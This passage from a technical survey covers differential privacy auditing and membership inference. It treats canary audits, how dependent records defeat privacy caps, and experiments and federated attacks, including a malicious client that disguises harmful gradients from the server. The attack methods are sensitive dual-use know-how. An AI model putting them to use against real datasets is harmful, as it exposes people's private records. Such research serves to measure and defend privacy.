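Xiang and colleagues' method closes the gap for simple Gaussian noise, with or without random sampling, when there are enough canaries. Auditors often report only their most confident guesses, which earlier methods treated as a random selection. The new method accounts for the fact that these guesses should be right more often. Xiang and colleagues argue that leaving this out made the earlier lower bounds looser than necessary. In tests on neural networks trained with DP-SGD, with 10,000 canaries and 5,000 reported guesses, their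 bounds were higher than those of both earlier methods at every setting they tried.

Agrawal and colleagues calculate ε from two Gaussian curves instead of yes-or-no guesses. They fit one curve to the scores of the included canaries and the other to the scores of the excluded ones, and allow for sampling error. In June 2026 they tested this on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8. They also deliberately introduced three mistakes of kinds that have occurred in real software.

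| Training | True ε | Bound, Steinke and colleagues' method | Bound, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | Bound, Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

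An audit exposes a mistake only if its lower bound on epsilon exceeds the claimed value of 8. The Gaussian method found all three mistakes, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method found two, and the oldest method found none. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

The Gaussian method's confidence level holds only if the scores follow Gaussian distributions. These three mistakes changed the centre or width of the distributions but left their shape almost intact. A mistake that distorted the shape could make the method's bound unreliable, whereas the two older methods make no assumption about the shape.

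### Auditors who see less, and audits of federations

The bounds drop sharply when the auditor sees only the finished model. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve these black-box audits by designing better canary images. They trained a model on half the canaries, calculated how changing each pixel would have affected the final losses, and adjusted the images to lower the loss on the included canaries and raise it on the rest. After repeating this many times, they added the images to the training data of a different model trained with DP-SGD.

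With 1,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8, the optimised images gave a bound of 0.73 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.41 for ordinary images. When the model had first trained on public data, the bounds were 1.21 and 0.69. The highest bound on any dataset was 1.48. At a claimed ε of 1, the optimised images were not consistently better, and on CIFAR-10 without public data they gave a bound of 0. Images chosen to produce long gradients did better than the optimised ones on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

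Boglioni and colleagues obtained these figures with Mahloujifar and colleagues' method. The same method gave 4.70 in the June 2026 tests, on the same type of network and with the same claimed ε. The main difference is that the auditor in the June tests inserted gradients and watched every step. A bound of 0.73 therefore doesn't show that an insider would learn little. It may also understate an outsider's best attack, since choosing the images better nearly doubled the bound without changing what the model leaked.

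Two audits designed for federated learning predate these methods. One, by Maddock and colleagues, creates an adversarial record and adds it to the data a client uses to compute its update. The other, by Andrew and colleagues, measures the angle between canary directions and the noisy gradient, and needs only one training run. Agrawal and colleagues compared their own method with Andrew and colleagues' audit on DP-FTRL, a training method that correlates noise across steps. Agrawal and colleagues' method gave tighter bounds, which they attribute to using scores from the whole run, whereas the earlier audit uses only the largest score from any step.

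An audit of a federation must also use the same messages the attacker sees, and its canary must match the unit of privacy, either one record or a client's whole dataset.

### Audits that exceed the stated ε

In November 2025, *Beyond Membership* reported audits whose lower bounds on ε were higher than the ε calculated for the training. This happened because the audit and the accounting used different definitions of neighbouring datasets. Such a result would normally point to a fault in the code or the proof.

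Most DP-SGD software calculates ε for adding or removing one record, which shifts the sum of gradients by at most the clipping norm C. In these audits, the attacker knew that one of two records had been used and had to say which. The auditors gave the two records gradients of length C in opposite directions, so exchanging them shifted the sum by 2C, twice what the accounting allowed for.

For example, in a single step with σ = 1 that uses every record, adding or removing a record gives μ = 1, an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and an advantage of 0.38 for the best attacker. Replacing a record gives μ = 2, an ε of about 10.0 at the same δ, and an advantage of 0.68. An audit that replaced a record and found ε ≥ 8 would be consistent with both calculations. The ε for replacing a record can therefore be more than twice the ε for adding or removing one. The rule that replacement doubles ε applies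 only if δ also grows, here from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.0008.

In experiments with purpose-built datasets and 25,000 training runs per estimate, the bounds exceeded the add-or-remove ε and closely matched the replacement ε. Auditors got similar results by inserting gradients, both when they adapted an existing image classifier to 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and when they trained a network on Purchase-100 from scratch. With ordinary-looking canary records, the bounds exceeded the add-or-remove ε on the photographs but not on Purchase-100.

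The add-or-remove guarantee still holds for whether a record was present. It understates the risk from an attacker who already knows that a patient took part and wants to learn which of two diagnoses the record contains. An audited lower bound on ε that exceeds the replacement ε would be evidence of a real fault.

### What independent canaries leave out

All the one-run audits use independent coin tosses to choose which canaries to include, so knowing that one was included doesn't help the auditor guess whether another was. Real records can be dependent. For example, someone who knows that one sister is in a hospital's data may be able to infer a good deal about whether the other is too. Xiang and colleagues' method handles dependence between guesses, which is different from dependence between the records themselves. The best gradient canaries are also designed to have nothing in common with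 the real records.

Suppose three relatives always join a study together, and each one's record shifts the model in the same direction by half a standard deviation of the noise. An audit that inserts canaries one at a time would measure μ = 0.5, which gives the best attacker an advantage of 0.20. An insider who wants to know whether the family took part can test for all three records at once, which raises μ to 1.5 and the advantage to 0.55, even though the audit was correct and the training met its guarantee for each record.

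## Why the proof fails when records depend on one another

Writers on federated learning may use "non-IID" to mean any of three things, each of which affects the caps on membership advantage differently. One is dependence between records, as when relatives always join a study together.

### Three meanings of "non-IID"

| Meaning | Hospital example | Effect on the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent records | Two sisters with a hereditary disease are both patients, so each one's record is evidence about the other's | The model can reveal one record through others, and the cap for Game 1 no longer holds |
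| Shifted non-members | An attacker tests a city hospital's patients against people from a rural register | The attacker can tell the groups apart without the model, so noise in training cannot help |
| Heterogeneous clients | One hospital treats children and another the elderly | None, if the attacker knows whom each hospital treats and non-members come from the same hospital's population |

Dependence between records, differences between clients, and a shift in the non-members can each occur without the other two. Suppose all four hospitals admit families at random from the same region, and the non-members also come from that region. The clients are then alike and the non-members are not shifted, but the sisters' records still depend on each other.

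Suppose every hospital draws its patients independently from the city, and the attacker knows this. One patient's record then gives the attacker no information about another's. But if the non-members come from the countryside, the attacker can identify the members by postcode alone.

Suppose each hospital draws patients independently from its own population. An attacker targeting a children's hospital must then distinguish its members from other children it was equally likely to admit. Swapping a member with a fresh patient from the same population changes no probabilities, so the earlier proof still works, however much the hospitals' populations differ.

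In practice, heterogeneity often comes with either distribution shift or dependence between records. If the non-members come from a different hospital, their data follows a different distribution from the members' data. If the attacker does not know what kind of patients a hospital treats, its records are dependent from the attacker's point of view, because learning that one patient is a child makes it more likely that the next is too.

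### The mixture game

Humphries and colleagues published the first version of their paper in 2020 as *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference*. Its proof used a thought experiment in which all the training images are bright and all the non-members are dark. An attacker can get an advantage of 1 by checking brightness without using the model, as with the pixel check that Erlingsson and colleagues describe. The example therefore shows the effect of drawing non-members from a different distribution than the training data, not what private training leaks.

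The final version, from 2023, has a game without this shortcut. With two equally likely sources of records, A and B, it goes as follows:

1. The owner secretly picks one source, draws all n training records from it and trains a model on them.
2. The owner tosses a fair coin. On heads, the owner shows the attacker a random training record. On tails, the owner shows a fresh record from the other source.
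3. The attacker, who knows what records from A and B look like but not which source the owner picked, also receives the model and answers "member" or "non-member".

The sources could be two hospitals with different patients. Humphries and colleagues mention a model trained on one hospital's triage records, which reflect where the hospital is and who lives nearby.

Without the model, every rule for guessing membership from the record has an advantage of 0. A record from A is a member if the owner picked A and the coin fell heads, and a non-member if the owner picked B and the coin fell tails. Each case has probability 1/4, so the record has a 50% chance of being a member. The same is true of a record from B.

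The attacker can try to infer from the model which source the owner used. If the model seems to have been trained on data from A, the attacker answers "member" for records from A and "non-member" for records from B. An attacker who identifies the owner's source correctly 90% of the time, and can always tell which source a record came from, has a true-positive rate of 0.9, a false-positive rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.8.

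This attack uses signs of the population that the other n − 1 records came from, so it works even if the model contains no trace of the target's own record. Differential privacy does not hide a population, and a model that revealed nothing about its training population would make poor predictions. Larger training sets make the attack easier because evidence about the population accumulates while the noise stays the same.

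### The proof, line by line

The earlier proof of the third cap exchanged a member with a fresh record. Working through the likelihoods instead shows exactly where the proof fails when records depend on one another. Let M be the training algorithm, θ the model it produces, z the record shown to the attacker and R the other n − 1 training records. M satisfies ε-differential privacy under the replace-one definition.

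1. The best attacker compares how likely the model is in the two cases:

   Λ = Pr(θ | z is a member) / Pr(θ | z is a non-member).

   The record alone is equally likely in both cases, so only this ratio matters.

2. If z is a member, the owner trained on z and on some R that the attacker does not know. The attacker averages over the possibilities:

   Pr(θ | z is a member) = Σ Pr(R | z is a member) · Pr(M(R, z) = θ), summed over R.

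3. If z is a non-member, some other record z′ had its place in the training set:

Pr(θ | z is a non-member) = Σ Pr(R, z′ | z is a non-member) · Pr(M(R, z′) = θ), summed over R and z′.

4. The datasets (R, z) and (R, z′) are neighbours, so differential privacy gives, for every R and z′,

   Pr(M(R, z) = θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(R, z′) = θ).

5. **This step uses independence.** If z carries no information about the other records, then

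   Pr(R | z is a member) = Pr(R | z is a non-member).

   Both averages then give each R the same weight, so the inequality for single datasets also holds for the averages.

6. Therefore Λ ≤ e^ε. The same argument with the two cases exchanged gives Λ ≥ e^(−ε), and the two limits together imply the cap (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The equation in step 5 is false in the mixture game. When z comes from A, the other training records all come from A if z is a member and from B if it is not. The two averages therefore run over different patients, and the inequality in step 4 cannot connect them because it compares datasets with the same R.

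Differential privacy still limits the ratio, but only through a chain of replacements. Any set of n records can become any other by replacing one record at a time, and each replacement changes the probability of θ by a factor of at most e^ε. After n replacements the limit is

Λ ≤ e^(nε).

For a hospital with 1,000 patients and ε = 0.1, this is e^100, which rules out nothing of practical interest.

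Humphries and colleagues simplify step 3 by treating a non-member as independent of the training set. The two are dependent in their game, because if a non-member comes from A, the owner must have trained on B. Correcting this widens the gap between the two averages further but doesn't change the limit e^(nε).

The exponent can be smaller if records depend on one another only within small groups. If the two sisters' records depend only on each other, the remaining records have the same weights in both averages, so only two records need replacing. The limit is then e^(2ε). At ε = 1, this raises the cap from 0.46 to 0.76, however many patients the hospitals have.

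### A count over 100 records

A published count shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a hospital has 100 records from one ward, each a 1 if the patient caught a certain infection and a 0 if not. Either everyone on the ward caught it or nobody did, with equal probability. The hospital adds Laplace noise with scale 10 to the number of infected patients and publishes the result. Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1, so the guarantee has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If the records were independent, the cap would be 0.05.

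In the mixture game, the two sources are an infected ward and a healthy one. The attacker takes any published number above 50 as a sign that the ward was infected. The true count is 0 or 100, so the attacker is wrong only if the noise moves it by more than 50 in the wrong direction. This has probability e^(−5)/2, or about 0.003. The true-positive rate is 1 minus this probability and the false-positive rate is equal to it, so the advantage is

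1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.993.

This is about twenty times the cap, even though the hospital added its noise correctly and the attacker saw nothing else. The same attack would have had an advantage of only about 0.02 if each patient had caught the infection independently with probability 1/2 and the non-members had come from the same population.

The attacker's success grows with the number of records that share the same value:

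| Records | Cap for independent records | Attacker's advantage | Cap from the factor e^(nε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.9999 |

This example reaches the full factor of e^(nε), because a published number of 100 or more is exactly e^10 times as likely from an infected ward as from a healthy one. To bring the advantage back down to 0.05, the hospital would have to increase the scale of the noise from 10 to about 975, which would make a count between 0 and 100 useless.

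The attacker's advantage can exceed the cap even when records are much less dependent than on wards where everyone or nobody is infected. Suppose each patient has a 60% chance of infection on one ward and a 40% chance on the other. For an attacker who does not know which ward supplied the data, the correlation between any two records is only 0.04. The attacker again guesses the ward from the published number, and answers "member" if the record has the value that is more common on that ward. The advantage is about 0.13, more than twice the cap.

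This attacker's advantage would stay at or below 0.20 however much data there was, whereas in the extreme case more data pushes it close to 1. Even someone who knew for certain which ward the hospital had used could compare it only with the target's single 0 or 1, which gives an advantage of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The advantage an attacker can gain through other people's records therefore depends on how clearly a single record shows its source, as well as on ε and the number of records. Medical records with many fields show far more about their source than one bit does.

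### Why an attacker who knows less can gain more

The third cap holds for the attacker in Game 2, who knows all the records but one, even if the records are dependent. But the attacker who exceeded the cap by a factor of twenty knew none of the records. This seems backwards, since extra knowledge cannot make the best attacker worse.

This is because the two attackers play different games. In Game 2, the other 99 records are fixed, and a coin decides whether the last one is z or z′. If all 99 are infected, the true count is either 100 or 99. The attacker can barely tell these apart from the published number, and the advantage is at most 0.05. The number reveals a lot about the other 99 patients, but the attacker already has their records. The coin also makes the last patient's status independent of the rest of the ward, because the patient is as likely to be uninfected as infected even when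 all the others are infected.

If an attacker in the mixture game receives 99 of the training records, the records still depend on one another. The attacker can immediately tell from them which ward the hospital used, and so can answer correctly before the hospital publishes anything.

| Attacker | Advantage before the count | Advantage after the count |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture game, knows no training records | 0 | 0.993 |
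| Mixture game, knows 99 training records | 1 | 1 |
| Game 2, knows the other 99 records | 0 | 0.05 |

In the mixture game, the better-informed attacker always does at least as well as the less-informed one, whose advantage comes almost entirely from the count. The count doesn't help the better-informed attacker. In the 60% and 40% version, an attacker who knows 99 of the training records can reach an advantage of about 0.19 without the count, compared with 0.13 for one who has only the count.

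Differential privacy limits what the output adds to the knowledge of an attacker who already knows every record but one. An attacker who knows less may learn about many other people from the output, and then use that information to infer something about the target. The guarantee against the first attacker therefore does not imply at least equal protection against the second.

The expected advantage that Bernau and colleagues calculate is therefore an upper limit for less informed insiders only if the records are independent. In the four-hospital federation, even three hospitals that pool their data know nothing at first about the fourth hospital's 1,000 patients. If those patients have something in common that the three hospitals don't know about, the updates may reveal it. The three hospitals may then infer a patient's membership more successfully than the formula predicts, even if the stated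 ε covers every message they see.

### From a theorem about all data to an attack on real locations

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that no method can publish useful results and also protect privacy under every possible assumption about how the data arose. If a published result is accurate enough to distinguish two very different datasets, one can always imagine a population in which a person's secret determines which of the two exists, so the result reveals the secret.

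*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an example in which Bob's medical record contains a sensitive value j between 1 and k, and the database happens to contain 10,000 × j cancer patients. A hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. An attacker can find j by dividing the published number by 10,000 and rounding. The result is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5,000, which has a probability of about e^(−500).

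A real population is unlikely to tie one man's record so neatly to tens of thousands of others. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also considered social networks, where such ties are more plausible. One friendship between members of two groups can lead to more, so a noisy count of the friendships between the groups may show whether the first one existed. *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2016) reports that the success of this inference varied with the model of network growth.

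Li, Qardaji and colleagues (2013), in *Membership Privacy*, identified the assumption under which differential privacy does limit membership inference. They describe an attacker by a prior belief, which assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and ask how far the output can change the attacker's belief that a given person is in the data. Positive membership privacy limits how far that belief can rise, and negative membership privacy limits how far it can fall. If the belief starts at probability p, positive membership privacy with parameter γ caps it at the smaller of γp and 1 − (1 − p)/γ. At γ = 1.25, for example, a belief of 20% can rise to at most 25%, and a belief of 80% to at most 84%.

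ε-differential privacy is provably equivalent to both kinds of membership privacy, with γ = e^ε, against all attackers who believe that each person's presence in the dataset is independent of everyone else's. These attackers may assign each person a different probability of being present. A method that protects membership against every such attacker must therefore be differentially private. This result is for the add-or-remove version of differential privacy. In the replace-one version, the attacker also knows the size of the dataset.

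The guarantee is insufficient against attackers who believe that people's presence in the dataset is linked. For example, such an attacker should toss one coin for all three relatives instead of one for each. Li (2023) explained in a later lecture, *Membership Inference Attacks against Classifiers*, why nobody can simply extend the protection to all beliefs. An attacker may believe that the dataset is one of two with no records in common. To hide which one it is, a method must produce nearly the same output for both, which would make its results almost useless. Kifer and Machanavajjhala reached a similar conclusion. Anyone who promises to limit membership inference therefore has to say which beliefs the promise covers.

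#### What Liu and colleagues calculated and measured

Liu and colleagues began with a database of two records. The first, D₁, is a random number between 0 and 1. The second is D₂ = 0.5·D₁ + 0.5·X, where X is another random number between 0 and 1. The database owner publishes the sum with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Changing D₁ from 0 to 1 would raise the sum by 1 if D₂ stayed fixed, but D₂ also rises by 0.5 on average, so the sum rises by 1.5. The probability of an output can then change by a factor of e^(1.5ε) instead of e^ε, or about 4.5 instead of 2.7 at ε = 1.

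Dependence can also make an inference harder. If the owner publishes the difference D₁ − D₂ with the same noise, the change in D₂ cancels half of the change in D₁, and the factor falls to e^(0.5ε). The effect thus depends on what the owner publishes as well as on the data.

Their formal description of the attacker, who knows every record except the target, does not quite fit this example, because the calculation averages over the possible values of D₂. Someone who knew D₂ could subtract it from the sum, and the output would change the odds for D₁ by a factor of at most e^ε. The larger factor applies to an attacker who does not know D₂, as in the ward example.

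Liu and colleagues then tried an attack on data from Gowalla, a service whose users shared their locations and listed their friends. The data covered 6,969 active users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 98,802 reported locations and 47,502 friendships. Each user's record held the coordinates of the six places they visited most. Liu and colleagues sorted the users into eight clusters by location, added Laplace noise to the centres of the clusters and gave the noisy centres to simulated attackers, who tried to infer a target's usual places.

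One attacker knew the records of all 6,968 other users but treated them as unrelated to the target's. A second attacker with the same records made smaller errors by giving more weight to places near the target's friends, since friends tended to visit places close to one another. A third knew only 3,500 of the other records but also used the friendships, and learned more about the target than the first did.

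Liu and colleagues measured how much each attacker learned by how far the attacker's uncertainty about the target's places fell. They proved that this fall cannot exceed ε for the attacker who ignores friendships, but found that it exceeded ε for those who used them. They concluded that these attackers had violated the differential privacy guarantee.

The measurement does not support such a strong conclusion. Liu and colleagues measured every attacker's initial uncertainty, 8.38 bits, without using the friendships. But the second attacker could have looked up where the target's friends went before seeing any cluster centres. Since this attacker already knew everyone else's record, the centres could change the odds between any two possible records for the target by a factor of at most e^ε. Any further change must have come from the friends' records. The third attacker may also have learned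 something about the missing users from the centres, but the experiment does not separate this from what the known friends' records revealed. The experiment shows that ties between people are useful for inference, but not how much the private release contributed.

Relatives' genetic records depend on one another because their genomes are similar. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples* describes an attack that uses this similarity to infer a person's genomic data from differentially private results.

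#### Dependence that shows only in rare outputs

Saeidian and colleagues define an output's leakage about a person's record as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any value of that record. In earlier work, they had shown that a method is ε-differentially private if and only if this leakage is at most ε for every record, every output and every distribution in which the records are independent. They proved that when records are dependent, a differentially private method's leakage can come arbitrarily close to that of publishing a person's record without noise.

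Their proof uses a noisy count of records that are 0 or 1. The target's record is 0 with probability α, which is below 1/2. With probability η, all the other records have the same value as the target's. Otherwise, every other combination of their values is equally likely.

Suppose α is 0.1, η is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and there are 100 other records. If the noisy count is 0 or below, the probability that the target's record is 0 rises from 10% to about 94%. If the records were independent, it could not rise above 11%. Counts this low occur in about 3% of releases.

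Saeidian and colleagues add that the result holds for weaker correlations, even if η shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of records n grows. This is true of the worst output, but such outputs also become rarer. With 1,000 other records and η = 0.01, a count of 0 or below identifies the target's value almost with certainty, but it occurs in only about one release in 2,000 and so would hardly affect the average advantage.

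## Experiments with dependent data and differing clients

Dependence between records can provably push membership advantage above its cap, but the proofs use artificial data. Humphries and colleagues looked for the same effect in real data, using neural networks trained with differential privacy. In their experiments, one owner trains one model and the attacker can only query it. Other researchers have attacked actual federations, but usually without noise or with clients whose data are alike.

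### The set-up of Humphries and colleagues

Humphries and colleagues based their tests on the mixture game. They divided a real dataset into groups, trained a model on records from one group, and took the non-members from the others. As a control, they pooled the same members and non-members, split them at random, and repeated the training and the attack. Comparing the two results shows how much the grouping helps the attacker.

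Each model had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained for 100 passes through the data. The optimiser was a private version of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Like DP-SGD, this version clips gradients and adds Gaussian noise. The experiments used a fixed δ of 10⁻⁵ and privacy settings ranging from ε = 0.01 to training without noise.

The experiments used three attacks: a shadow-model attack with five shadow models, a loss-threshold attack that used the average training loss as its threshold, and a second loss-threshold attack that used the known distribution of losses to choose the best threshold. None of these was adapted to exploit dependence, and attributes that would have named a record's group were removed. An attacker who knew about the groups might therefore do better than these results suggest.

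### Clusters, gender and education

The first test made the groups as different as possible. A clustering algorithm split the records of each class into two sets with dissimilar features, and the model trained on one set. On Adult, a census dataset on incomes, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the attacks' advantage was close to 1 for ε of 1 and above. This is well above the cap of 0.46 at ε = 1. Swapping the two clusters gave very similar results.

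On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, the best-threshold attack reached an advantage of almost 1 at ε = 10. This result is weaker evidence about the cap, because at that ε the cap permits almost perfect attacks even on independent records.

Real training sets are seldom divided so neatly, so Humphries and colleagues varied the share of men in the Adult training data from 0% to 100%. They removed gender from the records and kept the non-members half men and half women. With only women in the training data, the attacks did about as well at ε = 0.01, where the cap is only 0.005, as they did against a model trained without noise on equal numbers of men and women.

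When at least 75% of the training records came from men, the attack's advantage could be negative. The model predicted women's incomes more accurately than men's, even after training on men alone. A loss-threshold attack classifies well-predicted records as members, so it misclassified many of the women as members.

A test with education gave similar results. Incomes were easier to predict for people without a college education. The attack exceeded the cap when these people made up most of the training set and did poorly when the training set was mainly people with more education.

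The negative results point to a weakness in these two tests. Suppose a model predicts a low income for everyone, whatever its training data. Its ε is 0, and it reveals nothing about who was in the training set. Suppose also that 90% of women and 70% of men have low incomes, and that the non-members are half women and half men. A loss-threshold attack labels everyone with a low income a member. If all the members are women, its true-positive rate is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.80, for an advantage of 0.10. If all the members are men, the advantage is −0.10.

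In the mixture game, these effects cancel because the owner chooses the group in secret. In the gender and education tests, the non-members always came from the balanced group, so part of the measured advantage may come from the members being easier to predict. The clustered test on Adult avoids this problem because an attack that relied only on one cluster being easier to predict could not succeed in both directions. The models must therefore have leaked which cluster they were trained on.

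The gender test also shows why an owner might miss the risk. Humphries and colleagues set aside 2,500 records with the same share of men as the training data. The models were about as accurate on these as on the training records, especially at small ε. An owner who had only such data would conclude that the model had not overfitted and might underestimate how well an attacker could distinguish training records from the wider population.

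### Hospitals, schools and census extracts

The remaining tests used groups that could arise when organisations collect data:

| Members | Non-members | Advantage compared with shuffled records |
|---|---|---|
| One of four heart-disease hospitals, 123 to 303 patients | Patients of the other three, 617 to 797 | Clearly higher for each hospital |
| One Portuguese school, 423 students | Another school, 226 students | Higher |
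| One Texas health region, 10,000 hospital records | Other Texas regions, 10,000 records | Modestly higher, with a large relative increase for ε between 1 and 100 |
| One extract from the US census, 10,000 records | Another extract, 10,000 records | Considerably higher, and noise made little difference |

The four hospitals were in Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The model predicted whether a patient had heart disease from attributes such as age and cholesterol. The advantage rose whichever hospital supplied the training data, so the rise is unlikely to be due only to one hospital's patients being easier to diagnose.

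The effect was smallest on the Texas data, where the model had to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had received. Training on a single region made the model only slightly more accurate on members than training on the mixed records did, so a loss-based attack had little extra to exploit.

The two census extracts came from the same source and shared ten attributes, but different researchers had selected the records. Humphries and colleagues suggest that noise failed to help because its effect shrinks as the training set grows. This is plausible, but they used only one of the extracts for training. If its records were easier to predict, the attack would also have succeeded at any ε, and the published test can't distinguish between these explanations.

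#### Why the control slightly exceeded the cap

In the heart-disease tests, the advantage slightly exceeded the cap even for the shuffled records, which should have behaved like independent ones. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to sampling without replacement. With 303 training records out of 920, a third of the fresh records drawn in Game 1 would also be training records, which would reduce the measured advantage by a third. The experiments always used different records for members and non-members, so there was no such reduction.

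Sampling without replacement increases the measured advantage but cannot by itself push it above the cap. Suppose the owner picks 303 of the 920 records at random. If a record z is a member, the other 302 members are a random selection from the remaining 919 records. If z is not a member, the training set consists of 302 records selected in the same way, plus another record in z's place. The two cases differ by one replacement, so the cap still holds under a replace-one guarantee.

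Two other features of the experiment could explain the excess. Standard accounting for DP-SGD usually gives the ε for adding or removing a record, but this comparison needs the larger ε for replacing one. Choosing the best threshold on a small set of records may also have inflated the attack's measured advantage by chance. If the same records were used to choose the threshold and measure the attack's success, the average advantage against a model that revealed nothing would be about 0.04 for Cleveland and 0.06 for Switzerland, both well above the cap at ε = 0.01.

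### The NIST genomics event

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an event in which teams attacked models from a federation of four clients. Gustavo de Carvalho Bertoli, whose entry came first against the models with no noise and with ε = 200, analysed the results in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (April 2026). The models predicted the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 genetic variants. Each client had few records, so its model could easily memorise them.

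The attacker was the server, working with one of the clients. It could query each client's trained model but could not see parameters or gradients. It also had some records that might be members and others that were certainly not. It knew exactly which records the colluding client had used.

Bertoli's attack combined several weak signals:

1. For each client, seven standard classifiers learned to tell possible members from known non-members by the output of the client's model. Their training labels were poor. For the colluding client, only 13 of the 23 possible members were real members.
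2. A final classifier combined the seven scores with the model's loss on the record. It trained on the colluding client's records, whose membership the server knew.
3. Bertoli adjusted this classifier for each of the other clients using their known non-members, then assigned every test record to a client or to none of them.

The event scored the entries on 73 test records. The correct answer for each record was the client that had used it, or "none" if no client had, so these accuracies do not convert into membership advantage in the usual way. Bertoli puts the accuracy of random assignment at about 26%.

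| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records assigned correctly, Bertoli's attack | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Test records assigned correctly, best other entry | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Members found at no more than 1% false positives, Bertoli's attack | 46.2% | 30.8% | 0% |
| Members found at no more than 1% false positives, attack using only the loss | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the federated model in a separate simulation | About 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

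At ε = 200, Bertoli's attack assigned 28 of the 73 records correctly, compared with the 19 expected from random assignment. Its lead over the next entry was not statistically significant. At ε = 10, it assigned 18 correctly, no better than chance.

The true-positive rates show a risk at ε = 200 that is not apparent from the accuracies. A loss-based attack, a simplified version of LiRA, found almost every member without noise but none at ε = 200, where Bertoli's combined attack still found 30.8%. Someone who tested the noisy model with only the loss-based attack would have wrongly concluded that its members were safe from confident identification.

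These rates come from only 13 members and 103 non-members, all from the colluding client. The 30.8% rate is 4 of the 13 members, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 61%. At ε = 10 the attack found none of the 13, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. The attack was also trained on other records from that client, an advantage it would not have had against an honest client.

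The noisy and noiseless models also used different optimisers and different methods of normalising data inside the network, so some of the fall in accuracy from 53.4% to 38.4% may have causes other than the noise.

At ε = 10, the noise also seems to have destroyed much of the model's usefulness. Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of federated training with the data split evenly among the clients. At ε = 10, the final accuracy was between 16% and 47%, depending on how many passes each client made per round, while random guessing among the four colours would give about 25%. The attacks failed against models that had learned little an attacker could extract, and a guarantee with ε = 10 does not ensure that they would fail against other models.

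### How differences between clients affect the attacks

The NIST event did not vary how much the clients' data differed. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied this in *United We Defend*, with ten clients that trained image classifiers without differential privacy. They divided the images among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares, in which a parameter β controls how uneven the shares are. When β is infinite, all clients have the same mix of classes, and at 0.5 the mixes differ greatly.

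The table gives results on CIFAR-100 for three attacks that use information from many training rounds. FedMIA-II compares the target record's gradient with the updates of the target client and of the other clients. SeqMIA examines how the output of the client's own model changes, and FTA-C measures how quickly confidence in the record's class changes. An AUC of 0.5 means random guessing.

| β | AUC, FedMIA-II | Members found at 0.1% false positives, FedMIA-II | AUC, SeqMIA | AUC, FTA-C |
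|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.83 | 12.6% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 26.5% | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 58.6% | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 76.0% | 1.00 | 0.49 |

When the clients differed most, FedMIA-II identified six times as many members as when they were alike, while FTA-C fell to chance. The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10, where FedMIA-II's AUC rose from 0.57 for clients with identical mixes to 0.94 at β = 1, then fell to 0.90 at β = 0.5.

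Much of the increase may come from the choice of non-members. Members were records that the target client trained on, and 90% of the non-members were other clients' training records. If the target client has many pictures of foxes and the others have few, a picture of a fox probably belongs to the target client. An attacker who knows the target client's mix of classes can therefore guess membership from a picture's class alone, without using the model. The attacker's advantage is about 0.5 when each class is divided among the ten clients in Dirichlet shares with β = 0.5, and 0 when all clients have the same mix.

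Bai, Liu and colleagues tested DP-SGD only on evenly divided data, and they reported noise multipliers of 0.05 to 0.2 instead of an ε. Even at 0.2, the noise's standard deviation is only a fifth of the clipping length, so a single step that uses every record could give the best attacker an advantage of 0.99. Noise that defeats one attack may also have little effect on another. When all ten clients used DP-SGD, FedMIA-II's AUC was only 0.53, but SeqMIA's was 0.98, and it found 46.8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The model's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

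#### A malicious client

Differences between clients can also make an attack harder. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a dishonest client that trains on the target records with wrong labels, which raises the global model's loss on them. If an honest client holds one of these records, its training with the right label counteracts this effect. The attacker therefore treats a record as a member if the global model still classifies it correctly. To keep the server from detecting the attack, the attacker mixes the harmful gradients with normal ones. In the main version of the attack, it can see the honest clients' gradients and use them to disguise its own.

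The experiments had ten clients, one of them malicious. In the uneven split, each record had a 50% chance of going to the group of clients associated with its class. The table shows the attack's accuracy:

| Dataset | Even split, no noise | Uneven split, no noise | Even split, with noise | Uneven split, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
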